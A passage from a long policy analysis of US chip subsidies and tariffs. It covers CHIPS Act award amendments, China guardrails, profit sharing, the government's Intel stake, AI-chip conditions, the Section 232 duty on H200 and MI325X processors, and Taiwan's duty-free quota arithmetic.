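Officials had other ways to put pressure on companies. Schmidt recalled an applicant that also had business before the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. Linking that business to the application would have made it easier to get the investment, but the department's general counsel refused. Schmidt said that only the staff's own procedures and norms kept politics out, because no law specific to the programme did. He would generally prefer simple tax credits because of the risk of political abuse, but he defends discretion for chips, mainly because a few huge companies dominate the industry.

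### What changed under a new administration

In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to abolish the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce debt. Congress did not, and Commerce renegotiated awards instead. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that Commerce had amended its awards to 14 recipients by April 2026. Some amendments removed childcare requirements or gave companies more freedom in how they used training money. Others changed deadlines. One company got two more years for two projects and added a third that it could open sooner.

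By then Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded. Intel received $7.865 billion of this, including about $5.7 billion that was still unpaid when the government dropped the company's remaining milestones in exchange for shares. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, less than a quarter of their awards, because most of their milestones were not yet due. They had completed 24 milestones, each by its contractual due date if it had one. Another nine were behind their expected dates.

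The programme has also moved beyond chips. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, Commerce awarded five more companies grants for nine projects. Seven involve mining, metals or magnets, and the other two produce or package power semiconductors, so none adds directly to the supply of AI processors. Ten other companies with preliminary terms worth up to $1.3 billion in total still had no final award, although about 11% of the programme's money remained available. Wolfspeed was waiting for the largest sum, $750 million.

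The manufacturing grants fared much better than the CHIPS Act's separate $11 billion research fund, from which Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of awards. Most of that had gone to Natcast, a nonprofit that was setting up a national chip research centre. Commerce declared its agreement with Natcast void, saying the nonprofit's creation had broken federal law. GAO estimates that Commerce lost at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in administrative spending by changing its approach. The department also cancelled one of three $100 million awards for advanced packaging research and left the other two in doubt.

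Natcast had also signed agreements, so a signed agreement alone did not protect a recipient. Chipmakers had negotiated hard over when the government could withdraw, and they had fabs that the new administration wanted. They still depend on future administrations for most of their CHIPS Act money, since the last project milestone is due in October 2033, after two more presidential elections.

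## Conditions attached to public money, from limits on China to government shareholdings

A chipmaker that claims the Section 48D credit accepts limits on what it does in China and few other conditions. CHIPS Act grants carry similar limits, and most large ones also came with construction deadlines, training commitments and a promise to share unusually high profits. In August 2025 the government also began asking chipmakers for shares, starting with Intel. In exchange, it released Intel from most of the promises the company had made nine months earlier.

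| Condition | Section 48D credit | Intel's grant as signed in 2024 | Intel's grant since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on expansion in China | Ten years after property enters service | Ten years after the award | Unchanged |
| Limits on joint research with Chinese entities | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Construction milestones | None | Yes | None |
| Profit sharing | None | For projects in three states | None |
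| Workforce commitments | None | Yes | Only what the law requires |
| Ban on spending the money on dividends or buybacks | None | Yes | Unchanged |
| Government shareholding | None | None | 9.9% of the company |

### Building in China

The guardrails apply to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China has a large chip industry. The rules for grants and loans are in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the CHIPS office. For ten years after an award, a company may not materially expand its chipmaking in these four countries. A material expansion means a new plant, or extra floor space that raises an existing plant's capacity by more than 5%.

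NIST's first draft of the rule also covered new equipment. Chipmakers objected that they upgrade their machines all the time, and NIST settled on floor space, which is easier to monitor. A company can therefore install better machines in a Chinese plant and make more chips without breaking the terms of its grant. Export controls close much of this gap, because the US government said in 2025 that it would not license American tools for upgrading foreign companies' plants in China.

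The limits are looser for "legacy" chips, which for logic means the 28-nanometre generation or older. Under the matching tax rules, a company can enlarge an existing legacy plant by just under 10%. It can expand further, or build a new plant, if at least 85% of the output by value goes into products used in the country concerned. Companies wanted a threshold of 50%, but NIST refused because it did not want American money to support a surge of cheap Chinese exports that could undercut new American fabs. High-bandwidth memory cannot count as legacy because its stacked chips connect through channels in the silicon, a technique that NIST excludes from the legacy category.

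### Research partners

A company that takes a grant also promises not to conduct joint research with "foreign entities of concern", or license technology to them, in areas that raise national security concerns. One commenter asked NIST to limit the promise to technology that export rules already restrict. NIST refused, arguing that a company receiving public money should not do research that harms national security, even where export law allows it. It also refused to exempt research that draws on published information.

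NIST exempted work on international standards, customer support, research within a single corporate group and the technical exchanges a company needs to have its chips packaged in China. It reasoned that packaging plants pose a limited risk because they handle chips already made elsewhere, and that companies could not easily replace the Chinese plants. The first reason is less convincing for AI processors, which depend on advanced packaging, though the packaging exemption covers only what a company needs to use the service.

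### Repaying the money

A company must tell the Commerce Department about any significant expansion it plans in a country of concern, even if it thinks an exception applies. If the company breaks the limits, the department can recover the entire grant. For forbidden research, the department can choose a smaller penalty instead.

The tax rules are stricter. According to the IRS, a company that makes a forbidden expansion must repay all credits for property that entered service in the previous ten years, and cannot claim the credit for the year of the expansion. A company that had received $10 billion in credits for such property would owe all of it for a $500 million expansion in Shanghai. It can avoid repayment by abandoning the expansion within 45 days of an official notice.

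The tax credit's ten-year limit on expansion in China starts again with each new piece of property. TSMC's grant limits its expansion in China until November 2034, but if the company claims the credit on a fab that opens in December 2036, the credit's limit will apply until December 2046.

The threat weakens with time, however. In the IRS's example, the company repays what it received, without interest. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, a dollar repaid after nine years costs the company only 50 cents in present value.

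### A share of the profits

Commerce generally required profit sharing for grants above $150 million. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) contains the formula. Each year, Intel's accountants would add up the cash a project had generated since it began, before any debt payments. If the total passed an agreed threshold, Intel would owe the government a percentage of the excess, minus anything it had already paid:

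Payment = s × (F − T) − P

Here F is the project's total cash flow so far, T is the threshold, s is the government's share and P is the sum of earlier payments. Over the life of a project, Intel would pay back at most 75% of the grant money it had received for that project.

GAO found that the government's share ranged from about 2% to 31% across projects, and that the first threshold ranged from $3 million to $29.2 billion, with a median of $7.7 billion. A project with a $1 billion grant, the median threshold and the median share of 22% would pay the government $440 million if its total cash flow reached $9.7 billion. If the contract had the same cap as Intel's, payments would stop at $750 million, when cash flow reached about $11.1 billion.

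Intel's contract applied profit sharing to its projects in Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico, which had $5.94 billion in grants between them, but not to Oregon. The government could therefore have recovered at most about $4.5 billion, and only if all three projects did far better than Intel had forecast.

### The government's stake in Intel

By the summer of 2025 Intel had fallen behind TSMC and Samsung. President Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China, and the administration then sped up talks about taking shares, according to *How Trump Will Decide Which Chips Act Companies Must Give Up Equity*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. On 22 August Intel (2025) announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, for a 9.9% stake. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025)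 gives this as a share of Intel's "fully diluted" stock, which includes shares Intel may have to issue later.

The government had already promised Intel the $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS Act grant, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, the military chip programme. Sims, in *US government takes 10% stake in Intel*, puts the total at $11.1 billion, including grants Intel had received earlier. On that basis, taxpayers paid more than $25 a share.

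Trump indicated that the government was paying nothing for its stake in Intel. That is a fair description if Intel would have met its milestones and collected the federal money anyway. If Intel would have missed some of them, the government paid out money it could have kept.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a filing with the US markets regulator, gives the detailed terms. The government must vote with Intel's board on directors and most other matters, but it can vote freely on anything that would damage Intel's relationship with the government or its ability to honour the deal. The government also has no board seat, so its formal control over the company is slight.

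The government's most useful right is a warrant, an option to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, or about 5% of the company. The government can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51% within five years. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage a sale of the foundry, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Intel placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as the government pays out the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money is never paid, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the remaining shares free and Intel cancels the rest. This gives the government an incentive to withhold the money, because it runs the programme and could gain up to 79 million shares, worth about $1.6 billion at $20 each, by paying nothing.

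The deal closed on 27 August. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date, the government gave up the project milestones, profit sharing, workforce requirements beyond those in law, and most other restrictions. It kept the limits on China and joint research, the ban on using the money for dividends or share buybacks, and a restriction on takeovers by foreign entities of concern.

Intel's original contract reserved $1.5 billion for a new fab in Ohio. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion across its projects, and it now keeps the Ohio money whether or not it finishes that fab. The government gave up its claim on particular factories in exchange for a share in Intel, which might be more profitable if it cancelled one of them.

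### Stakes since Intel

An official told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department did not want shares in companies expanding their American investments, such as TSMC and Micron, but might ask others for equity. Companies without a final award had less power to refuse. Wolfspeed, for example, still had no final award in July 2026. GlobalFoundries, which had a final award, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it.

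Commerce also asked for shares in return for USA Rare Earth's grant and loan. Under the January 2026 terms, the company would give the government about 16.1 million shares and a warrant for another 17.6 million, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce’s CHIPS Office Signs LOI With USA Rare Earth*. Equity is still not a standard condition of factory funding. Commerce can give makers of chip materials and equipment an ordinary grant or loan, according to *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown.

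Shares have become the usual price of research money. Commerce's current terms let it demand shares, warrants, royalties or licences to a company's inventions. Mayer Brown found that every award proposed or made under them by August 2026 appeared to involve a minority stake. Three rounds of preliminary agreements in 2026 covered 20 companies and more than $3.2 billion:

- In May, Commerce proposed over $2 billion for nine companies, mostly for quantum computing, including $1 billion for IBM.
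- In July, the Department of Commerce announced $874 million for seven companies working on hardware for AI and other advanced computing. GlobalFoundries would receive up to $300 million for optical links between AI processors, and Kepler up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory.
- In October, it proposed $389 million for four companies in power electronics and materials, in return for non-voting shares, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*.

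These are letters of intent, and Commerce still has to check the companies before making final awards. If it makes those awards, the government will hold stakes in several companies that design or supply AI hardware, stakes that its factory grants never gave it.

### Whether the government may take shares

The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department support factories with direct funding, loans and loan guarantees. The best legal argument for taking shares in Intel rests on the company's 2024 contract, which Intel and the department signed as an "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". Under this argument, the terms can include shares, much as they can include profit sharing. An opponent could reply that Congress provided the money to build factories, and that most of Intel's funding no longer depends on building any.

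Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could declare all or part of the deal void. Commerce can also change the terms unilaterally to comply with future federal laws, and Intel told shareholders that enforcing a contract against the government is inherently uncertain. Intel also warned that foreign countries could apply their own subsidy laws to a company with the US government as a major shareholder. Customers outside the United States provided 76% of its revenue in 2024.

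### Who gains from public ownership

Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that the previous administration had given chipmakers money "for free", and that taxpayers should get a stake in the companies in return. Unlike profit sharing, shares have no cap on what the government can earn. Asking for shares also helps show which companies need support, because a company that would build anyway has little reason to give up equity. TSMC's executives had preliminary discussions about returning their subsidies if the administration asked for shares, people familiar with the talks told the Wall Street Journal. If TSMC had returned its $6.6 billion and still built in Arizona, taxpayers would have saved money.

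But a grant encourages a company to build at home because the company gives up little in return. If the company must issue shares worth as much as the grant, its existing owners gain nothing. The $2.3 billion grant in the worked example above would then do almost nothing to close the gap between the home fab and the foreign one. Intel told its shareholders that after the conversion it would no longer benefit from the lower operating costs that grants had allowed. The cash still helps a company that cannot easily raise money elsewhere, which was truer of Intel in 2025 than of TSMC.

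Seeking a good return may also make the government's money less useful, because the companies with the best prospects are often those that private investors would fund anyway. When Commerce decides whether to invest in a research company or pay for a single project, it considers which is more likely to earn the government a profit.

Ownership also gives the government conflicting interests. The government sets the tariffs, export controls and military orders that affect Intel's profits, and it regulates Intel's rivals. 鉅亨網's *美商務部宣布撥款8.74億美元給7家科技公司 並要求股權回報*, a Taiwanese financial news report, describes critics' fears that the stakes will blur the line between regulating companies and running them, and make it harder for the companies to act independently abroad. Scissors, who supports the CHIPS Act's security aims, worries that the first firms to receive subsidies could keep winning at other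 firms' expense after the technology has moved on. That risk is greater when the government owns shares in a recipient, because it would lose money if the recipient failed.

The United States has usually taken stakes in companies during wars or financial crises, as it did with banks and carmakers in 2008. The early chip deals also worked partly as a penalty, since companies that promised more investment could keep their grants without giving up shares. This rewards companies for announcing large investments, which costs them much less than building fabs.

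### Conditions aimed at AI

Chip subsidies already carry early versions of the conditions that AI governance researchers want. Under the CHIPS Act, applicants for factory grants had to identify their customers or types of customer, plan for supply-chain security risks and have policies against counterfeit and relabelled chips, according to NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*. GAO found that some recipients had also made commitments such as giving the Defense Department priority access to critical technologies. None of these terms was written for AI, and each would work differently for an AI processor.

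Priority supply is the simplest condition to carry out, because a fab decides which wafers to process first. But a foundry cannot sell the government Nvidia's processors without Nvidia's consent, so the government would also need an agreement with the designer. The Defense Production Act already lets officials put their orders first at American plants, so a subsidy contract would add most if it also covered a company's plants abroad.

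Production reporting, as in the proposed registry of AI chips, is harder to require through conditions on factory awards. TSMC knows how many wafers it processes for Nvidia, but Nvidia and the server makers know much more about where the finished processors go. Nvidia, Google and AMD were not among the 19 companies with factory awards by July 2025, so a condition on those awards would not bind them.

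Memory makers are a partial exception. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and all three have CHIPS Act awards. If they reported their worldwide sales, officials could make a rough independent check on how many AI processors other companies were building. The reports still wouldn't show who ended up with the processors.

Chipmakers have already argued with the government about tracking. To use the 85% exception for legacy chips, a company must know where people use the final products. Companies told NIST that distributors resell their chips so many times that following each one is difficult, if not impossible, and asked to count the first place of delivery instead. NIST refused, saying companies could develop tracking systems. AI processors should be easier to follow because they are expensive and go into large servers, but designers, server makers and data-centre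 owners would do most of the tracking.

A foundry also can't add a location tracker or a usage meter to a chip that another company designed. The government could bar subsidised fabs from making AI processors without such features, but if the ban covered only American plants, designers could send their orders to Taiwan. A subsidy contract can restrict a company's plants abroad, as the China guardrails do. But TSMC could refuse such terms, because its grant is only about a tenth of what an analyst expected it to spend on plants and equipment in 2026.

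The government can require trackers more directly by regulating chip designers. Its November 2026 export rule already makes foundries check who designed an advanced chip before they deliver it. The government can also fund the technology. The July research awards included up to $34 million for OBSIDIA Semiconductors to develop ways to detect counterfeit or malicious components and trace where parts for AI systems come from.

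Congress would have more bargaining power if it attached reporting rules to an extension of the tax credit rather than to grants. Even at the old rate, the estimated credit for TSMC's Arizona site was about two and a half times the site's grant, so TSMC would find the credit harder to turn down. The IRS would then have to check production records or rely on the Commerce Department to do it.

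## Tariffs on chips, and relief for companies that invest

A government can bargain with grants and tax credits only while it has money to offer, but a tariff lets it bargain with access to its market. The Trump administration wants chipmakers to build in the United States in return for relief from a broad tariff on foreign chips. In early December 2026 that tariff was still a plan, and the only Section 232 duty on chips was a narrow 25% one, in force since January, that applied mainly to AI processors on their way to China.

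### How a Section 232 tariff comes about

Under Section 232, the Commerce Department first investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), officials don't have to show that foreign companies traded unfairly or that American producers suffered, as they would under other US trade laws. If the Secretary of Commerce finds a threat, the president can impose tariffs, negotiate with foreign governments or do both. The law requires the president to treat the country's economic welfare as part of its security, so the test is easy to meet for a product as widely used as chips.

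The chip investigation began on 1 April 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent President Trump the report on 22 December. Commerce has not released it, so outsiders know its findings only from Trump's summary in Proclamation 11002 of 14 January 2026. The proclamation orders negotiations and says the president may take further action if they produce no agreement within 180 days. That period ended on 13 July.

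Section 232 tariffs have a firmer legal basis than many of Trump's other tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law (National Law Review, *Tariff-ied!*, 2026), but those imposed under Section 232, a separate law, stayed in force.

### Two chips and a long list of exemptions

The January duty is 25% of a product's value. It applies only to products that contain a processor within one of two narrow performance bands, which U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) sets out. The bands use two measures. One is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can exchange data with its memory. The other is total processing performance, or TPP, which US export rules also use. Mondaq (2026) gives the formula:

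TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (2 × 990 × 8). Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second.

| TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
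| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the same two models as examples. Each band has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so Nvidia's newer and faster processors, including Rubin, are not subject to the tariff. The H100 has the same processing performance as the H200 but slower memory, so it also falls outside the bands.

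Even an H200 is exempt if the importer declares that it is for one of seven uses in the United States:

- a data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI
- repairs or replacements
- research and development
- a start-up, which generally means a company with annual revenue below about $1 billion
- consumer products outside data centres, including PCs and cars
- civil industry outside data centres, such as factory robots
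- the public sector

Lutnick can add other uses that help to build up the US technology supply chain.

### Which shipments still pay

As written, the duty could apply to some American buyers. Not counting cooling, 100 megawatts would power roughly 80,000 H100s. A large bank that put 5,000 H200s in an ordinary data centre would use far less than 100 megawatts and would not count as a start-up. It would have to claim another exemption, perhaps research, which the customs guidance defines broadly enough to include developing new products and services. White & Case think the duty is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country, and note that the instructions don't explain how an importer should prove what a chip is for.

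The shipments clearly subject to the tariff are those that pass through the United States on their way to China. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge would have been open to challenge. An import duty raises the same money if the chips have to enter the United States first.

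A new export rule, published a day after the proclamation, lets officials consider licences to export these chips to China case by case, where previously they would normally have refused. The chips must first enter the United States for independent testing. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the easier policy does not cover re-exports to China from other countries, so companies cannot use it to avoid the duty by shipping the chips from elsewhere. Importers normally get most of a duty back if they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules out refunds.

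The rule also limits a company's shipments to China and Macau to half of what it ships to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The duty on those sales could have been at most about $600 million, and less if some of the chips were other models or if their customs value was below the sale price.

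China had been holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to favour its own chipmakers. It let in a limited number in August but required Chinese companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Unless sales resume, the duty will raise very little revenue.

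The tariff was never likely to bring factories to the United States either. Nvidia could avoid it by having the H200 both made and packaged there, but few companies would move production of an ageing chip for sales that either government can stop.

For AI governance, the import declarations may matter more than the money. Anyone who imports goods under the three customs headings for computers and their parts must now declare whether they contain a covered chip and, to claim an exemption, what the chip will be used for. If the bands had no upper limit, customs officers would have a record of most AI processors that enter the country and their stated uses, similar to part of the chip registry that governance researchers have proposed. The record's accuracy would depend on how well officials checked the declarations, and it would not include chips shipped directly from Taiwan to data centres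 in other countries.

### The broad tariff that has not arrived

Lutnick recommended a second phase after the negotiations, with a "significant" tariff on chips in general and an offset for companies that invest in American production. The proclamation gives no rate or date for this phase and commits Trump only to considering it. It also lists chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips as possible targets.

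Two deadlines have since passed. Officials had to report on the negotiations by 14 April 2026, and Lutnick had to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July so that Trump could decide whether to change the existing duty. Lutnick's report had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The proclamation requires him to inform the president, not the public, so he may have completed the review without publishing it.

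Stan describes American data-centre operators as working from an assumption until they know whether their exemption will survive. Ending the exemption would affect them less than they might expect, because the duty would then apply to H200s and MI325Xs but not to newer processors, which are outside the bands. To tax most of the hardware in new AI data centres, Trump would also have to change the bands.

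On 2 September Lutnick described the coming policy as "if you build here, you don't pay", according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He confirmed that relief for foreign companies would depend on their investment in American chipmaking and pointed to the administration's deals with drug companies as a model. A week earlier, Politico had reported that officials were considering duties on laptops, game consoles and servers as well as chips. Another idea was to set a separate rate and quota for each country.

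The next round of proposed tariffs also exempts chips. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed duties on 14 economies under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. They would mostly replace the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down. Mint reports that chips, servers, PCs, smartphones and most chipmaking equipment are exempt, but technology from China would face an extra duty of up to 10%. Public comments are due by 5 January 2027, hearings start on 25 January, and the deadline for a final decision is 11 March.

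Mint describes the exemptions as further evidence that the administration treats technology companies more gently than others. The exemptions would also make sense if the administration planned to tariff chips under Section 232, because Trump has usually exempted products covered by a Section 232 tariff from his other tariffs. In late November Taiwan's cabinet said Washington had not yet announced the broader chip rate, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump renewed the threat in early December, warning that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

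### Taiwan's duty-free quota

The deal that the United States and Taiwan reached in January 2026 is the clearest guide to how an offset might work. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. In return, companies that build American plants can import chips duty-free in proportion to their new capacity. The quota is 2.5 times that capacity during construction and 1.5 times once the plant is finished, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production*. Chips outside the quota would face a tariff of at most 15% and no other tariffs, and Taiwan would get any lower rate that the United States sets for chips generally.

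The quota falls because the new plant starts to supply chips itself. If *K* is the plant's yearly output, the company can sell American customers the following amounts without paying duty:

During construction: 2.5*K* of imports

Afterwards: 1.5*K* of imports + *K* made in the United States = 2.5*K*

A company can therefore avoid the tariff completely if its new American capacity equals 40% of its American sales (1 ÷ 2.5). Lutnick has claimed that Taiwan agreed to move as much as 40% of its chip capacity. That would be much more, because Taiwanese companies also sell chips to the rest of the world.

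The quota makes even a low tariff a strong reason to build at home. The fab in the earlier worked example would earn $8 billion a year and be worth $6.4 billion less to its owner at home than abroad. Suppose the owner sells $20 billion of chips a year to American customers, including everything the new fab makes. If it builds abroad, a 15% tariff on all of those chips costs $3 billion a year. If it builds at home, it pays nothing, because the quota covers all $20 billion (2.5 × 8). Over ten years at the same 8% discount rate, the difference is worth about $20 billion (6.71 × 3), more than three times the $6.4 billion gap. A tariff of just under 5% would close the gap.

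Without the quota, only the new fab's own $8 billion of yearly output would avoid the duty, and closing the gap would take a tariff of about 12% (6.4 ÷ (6.71 × 8)). The quota lowers the rate needed because one new fab also exempts the company's other imports. That helps a company as large as TSMC but does little for a newcomer with no imports.

However, the formula would give companies good reason to build slowly unless officials set firm deadlines. The company in the example saves the full $3 billion a year in duty while the plant is under construction. Finishing the plant saves no more duty and adds $500 million a year in running costs.

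Taiwan's taxpayers would also lose $20 billion on the deal if the credit guarantees cost 8% of the amount guaranteed, the rate Congress assumed for CHIPS Act loans when it set their budget.

### What South Korea and Japan were promised

Washington has also reached framework agreements with South Korea and Japan that tie lower chip tariffs to investment, but neither agreement has a published quota formula like Taiwan's. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Washington promised South Korea terms no less favourable than those for any partner with at least as much chip trade as South Korea, which effectively means Taiwan. Japan's negotiators said in July 2025 that Washington had promised not to set higher tariffs on Japan's chips than on any other country's.

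| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the United States | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | $200 billion package still under discussion in October 2026, among other commitments | $550 billion |
| Future Section 232 tariff on chips | Zero within the quota, at most 15% outside it | No less favourable than for a partner with as much chip trade | No higher than any other country's |
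| Section 301 rate proposed for other goods | Up to 15% | Up to 15% | Up to 15% |
| Alternative Section 301 rate | 25% | 25% | 20% |

The Trade Representative could use the alternative rates if a country did not keep its commitments. The promise to Japan is the simplest, but American officials could plausibly read it as matching either Taiwan's zero rate within its quota or the 15% ceiling. Japanese chips could enter duty-free without any new fabs under the first reading, while Japan would get much less under the second.

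South Korea's promise may be worth less than it appears, because Taiwan's terms suit a foundry better than a memory maker. Korean officials told Korea JoongAng Daily in October that Washington wanted more chip investment on top of the $200 billion package. The newspaper argues that TSMC gains from being near its American customers, whereas memory makers keep costs down by concentrating production in large clusters. SK hynix's $4 billion plant in Indiana will package high-bandwidth memory but not make the memory chips. If a quota counted only wafer-processing capacity, the plant would add nothing to SK hynix's quota, even though it would fill one of the main gaps in the American supply chain for AI chips.

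American export controls also work against the tariff threat. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK hynix, planned to invest about $45 billion in two New York state plants for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. According to Lee, it expected sales from an expanded plant in Dalian, China, to help pay for them. The US government did not license the American equipment needed for the Dalian expansion, and Solidigm dropped the New York plants. US officials may still have been right to refuse, but it would be unfair of them to take the cancellation as a sign that the company was unwilling to invest.

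The Trade Representative's Section 301 report on South Korea adds a different kind of pressure, with the complaint that government support encourages companies to make more memory chips than the market needs. The report gives the two Korean companies' share of the world DRAM market as more than 70%, although Counterpoint Research's figures for the spring of 2026 add up to 63%. Although DRAM is scarce and prices are soaring, the Trade Representative argues in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion* that a glut could arrive once the new fabs open, and the memory industry's history supports this. But the proposed tariff exempts chips, so Korean makers of other goods would pay for it.

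### Chips that arrive inside other goods

A tariff on chips alone would miss most of the chips Americans buy. *Short-Circuited*, an ITIF study by Ezell, Long and Ostertag (2025), reports that the United States imported $46.3 billion of semiconductors in 2024, when world sales were $627 billion. If the country consumes a quarter of the world's chips, as Lutnick's investigation found, it used about $157 billion worth that year, and direct imports covered only about 30% of that. American fabs supplied some of the rest, but most came inside phones, servers, cars and other products. Taiwanese chipmakers told UDN that they mostly ship to assembly companies and that tariffs had little real effect on them in 2025.

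This greatly weakens the offset. If a 15% tariff would have applied to only 30% of the example company's $20 billion in American sales, avoiding it is worth about $6 billion over ten years, slightly less than the cost gap.

It would also put American assembly plants at a disadvantage. Suppose a server costs $100,000, including $60,000 of foreign chips, and the tariff is 25%. A company that assembles the server in Texas pays $15,000 in duty on the chips, while one that assembles it in Mexico and ships it to Texas pays no duty.

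The government could tax the chips inside imported goods, but customs officers would need to know what each chip was worth and where it came from. Ezell and colleagues report that a modern car contains 1,000 to 3,000 chips. Taxing the full value of the product is much simpler, and the January duty does this for a server that contains an H200. The duty on the server from Mexico would be $25,000, including $10,000 on parts that are not chips. This tax would favour assembly in Texas but raise prices for everyone who buys servers.

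Officials also have to decide what counts as an American chip. If TSMC makes a processor in Arizona and sends it to Taiwan for packaging, the processor comes back as an import. White & Case noted in January that the rules on origin were still unsettled. A rule that treated such chips as foreign would tax the output of the fabs the policy is meant to attract, at least until more plants for advanced packaging open in the United States.

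### Higher costs for fabs and data centres

The Section 232 investigation also covered chipmaking equipment, which new American fabs need in large quantities. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that each percentage point of duty on manufacturing inputs raises the cost of building a fab by 0.64%, according to Ezell and colleagues. At that rate, a 25% duty would add 16%, or about $3.7 billion for the $23 billion fab in the worked example, which is nearly half of what the 35% tax credit would provide. The association represents companies that would pay the duty, but its estimate is not far above the 0.5% implied by the earlier assumption that imported equipment makes up half of a fab's cost.

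The proposed Section 301 tariffs mostly avoid this problem. TSMC would pay nothing extra to import ASML's lithography machines, though Mint reports that some parts for chip-testing equipment are not exempt. An offset could also exempt equipment for companies building fabs, but their suppliers would need the same exemption.

For AI developers, the main cost would come from a tariff on data-centre chips. Ezell and colleagues report that chips can account for up to 60% of a data centre's cost. If a 25% tariff covered all of them and buyers paid it in full, the data centre would cost up to 15% more. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that applying the 25% rate to data centres would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and lead to the loss of 243,000 jobs. It also expects companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450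 billion of planned capacity. The existing duty covers only two ageing chips, so the association is presumably assuming a much wider tariff.

If the administration exempts data centres, the tariff does little to bring production of AI processors and high-bandwidth memory to the United States, because nearly all of them go into data centres. Without an exemption, American developers pay more for compute while rivals in other countries do not. A quota like Taiwan's would avoid most of that cost, but only for chips from companies that build enough American capacity.

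### ITIF's model of a blanket tariff

Ezell and colleagues tried to estimate what a tariff on all chip imports would cost the economy. Their model has no offset. It assumes that a higher chip tariff raises the price of information and communication technology (ICT), so businesses buy less equipment and become less productive. For a 25% tariff, the first-year calculation has four steps:

1. The average existing tariff is 2.88%, so the price rises by about 22%.
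2. Each 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 1.15%, so they fall by 25.4%, or $11.8 billion of the $46.3 billion in imports.
3. The country's stock of ICT equipment is worth $396 billion, so it is 3% smaller than it would have been.
4. Each 1% cut in that stock lowers GDP by 0.06%, so growth falls by 0.18 percentage points.

| Tariff | Price increase | Growth lost in first year, percentage points | Growth lost in tenth year, percentage points |
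|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 22% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 47% | 0.38 | 2.56 |

They estimate that a 25% tariff would cost $1.4 trillion in lost output over ten years, or $4,208 per person. In the tenth year, the government would collect $21 billion from the tariff but lose $186 billion in other taxes.

The model's long-run loss estimates deserve little weight. In the model, the country's ICT stock falls by 24% in the first year of the tariff. This is consistent with a calculation in which equipment loses 32.4% of its value, or $128 billion, and the only new investment is the $34.5 billion of chips still imported under the tariff. Without the tariff, the same calculation gives a fall of 21%. The estimated losses seem to grow over time mainly because the model measures them against a stock that would shrink even without the tariff.

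The first-year estimate also looks too high. A loss of $122 per person is about $41 billion across the population, or $3.50 for every dollar of equipment that businesses don't buy. Few investments pay back that much in a year. The estimate is probably too high because ITIF calculated the ICT stock from manufacturing equipment alone and then applied a relationship that holds for the whole economy.

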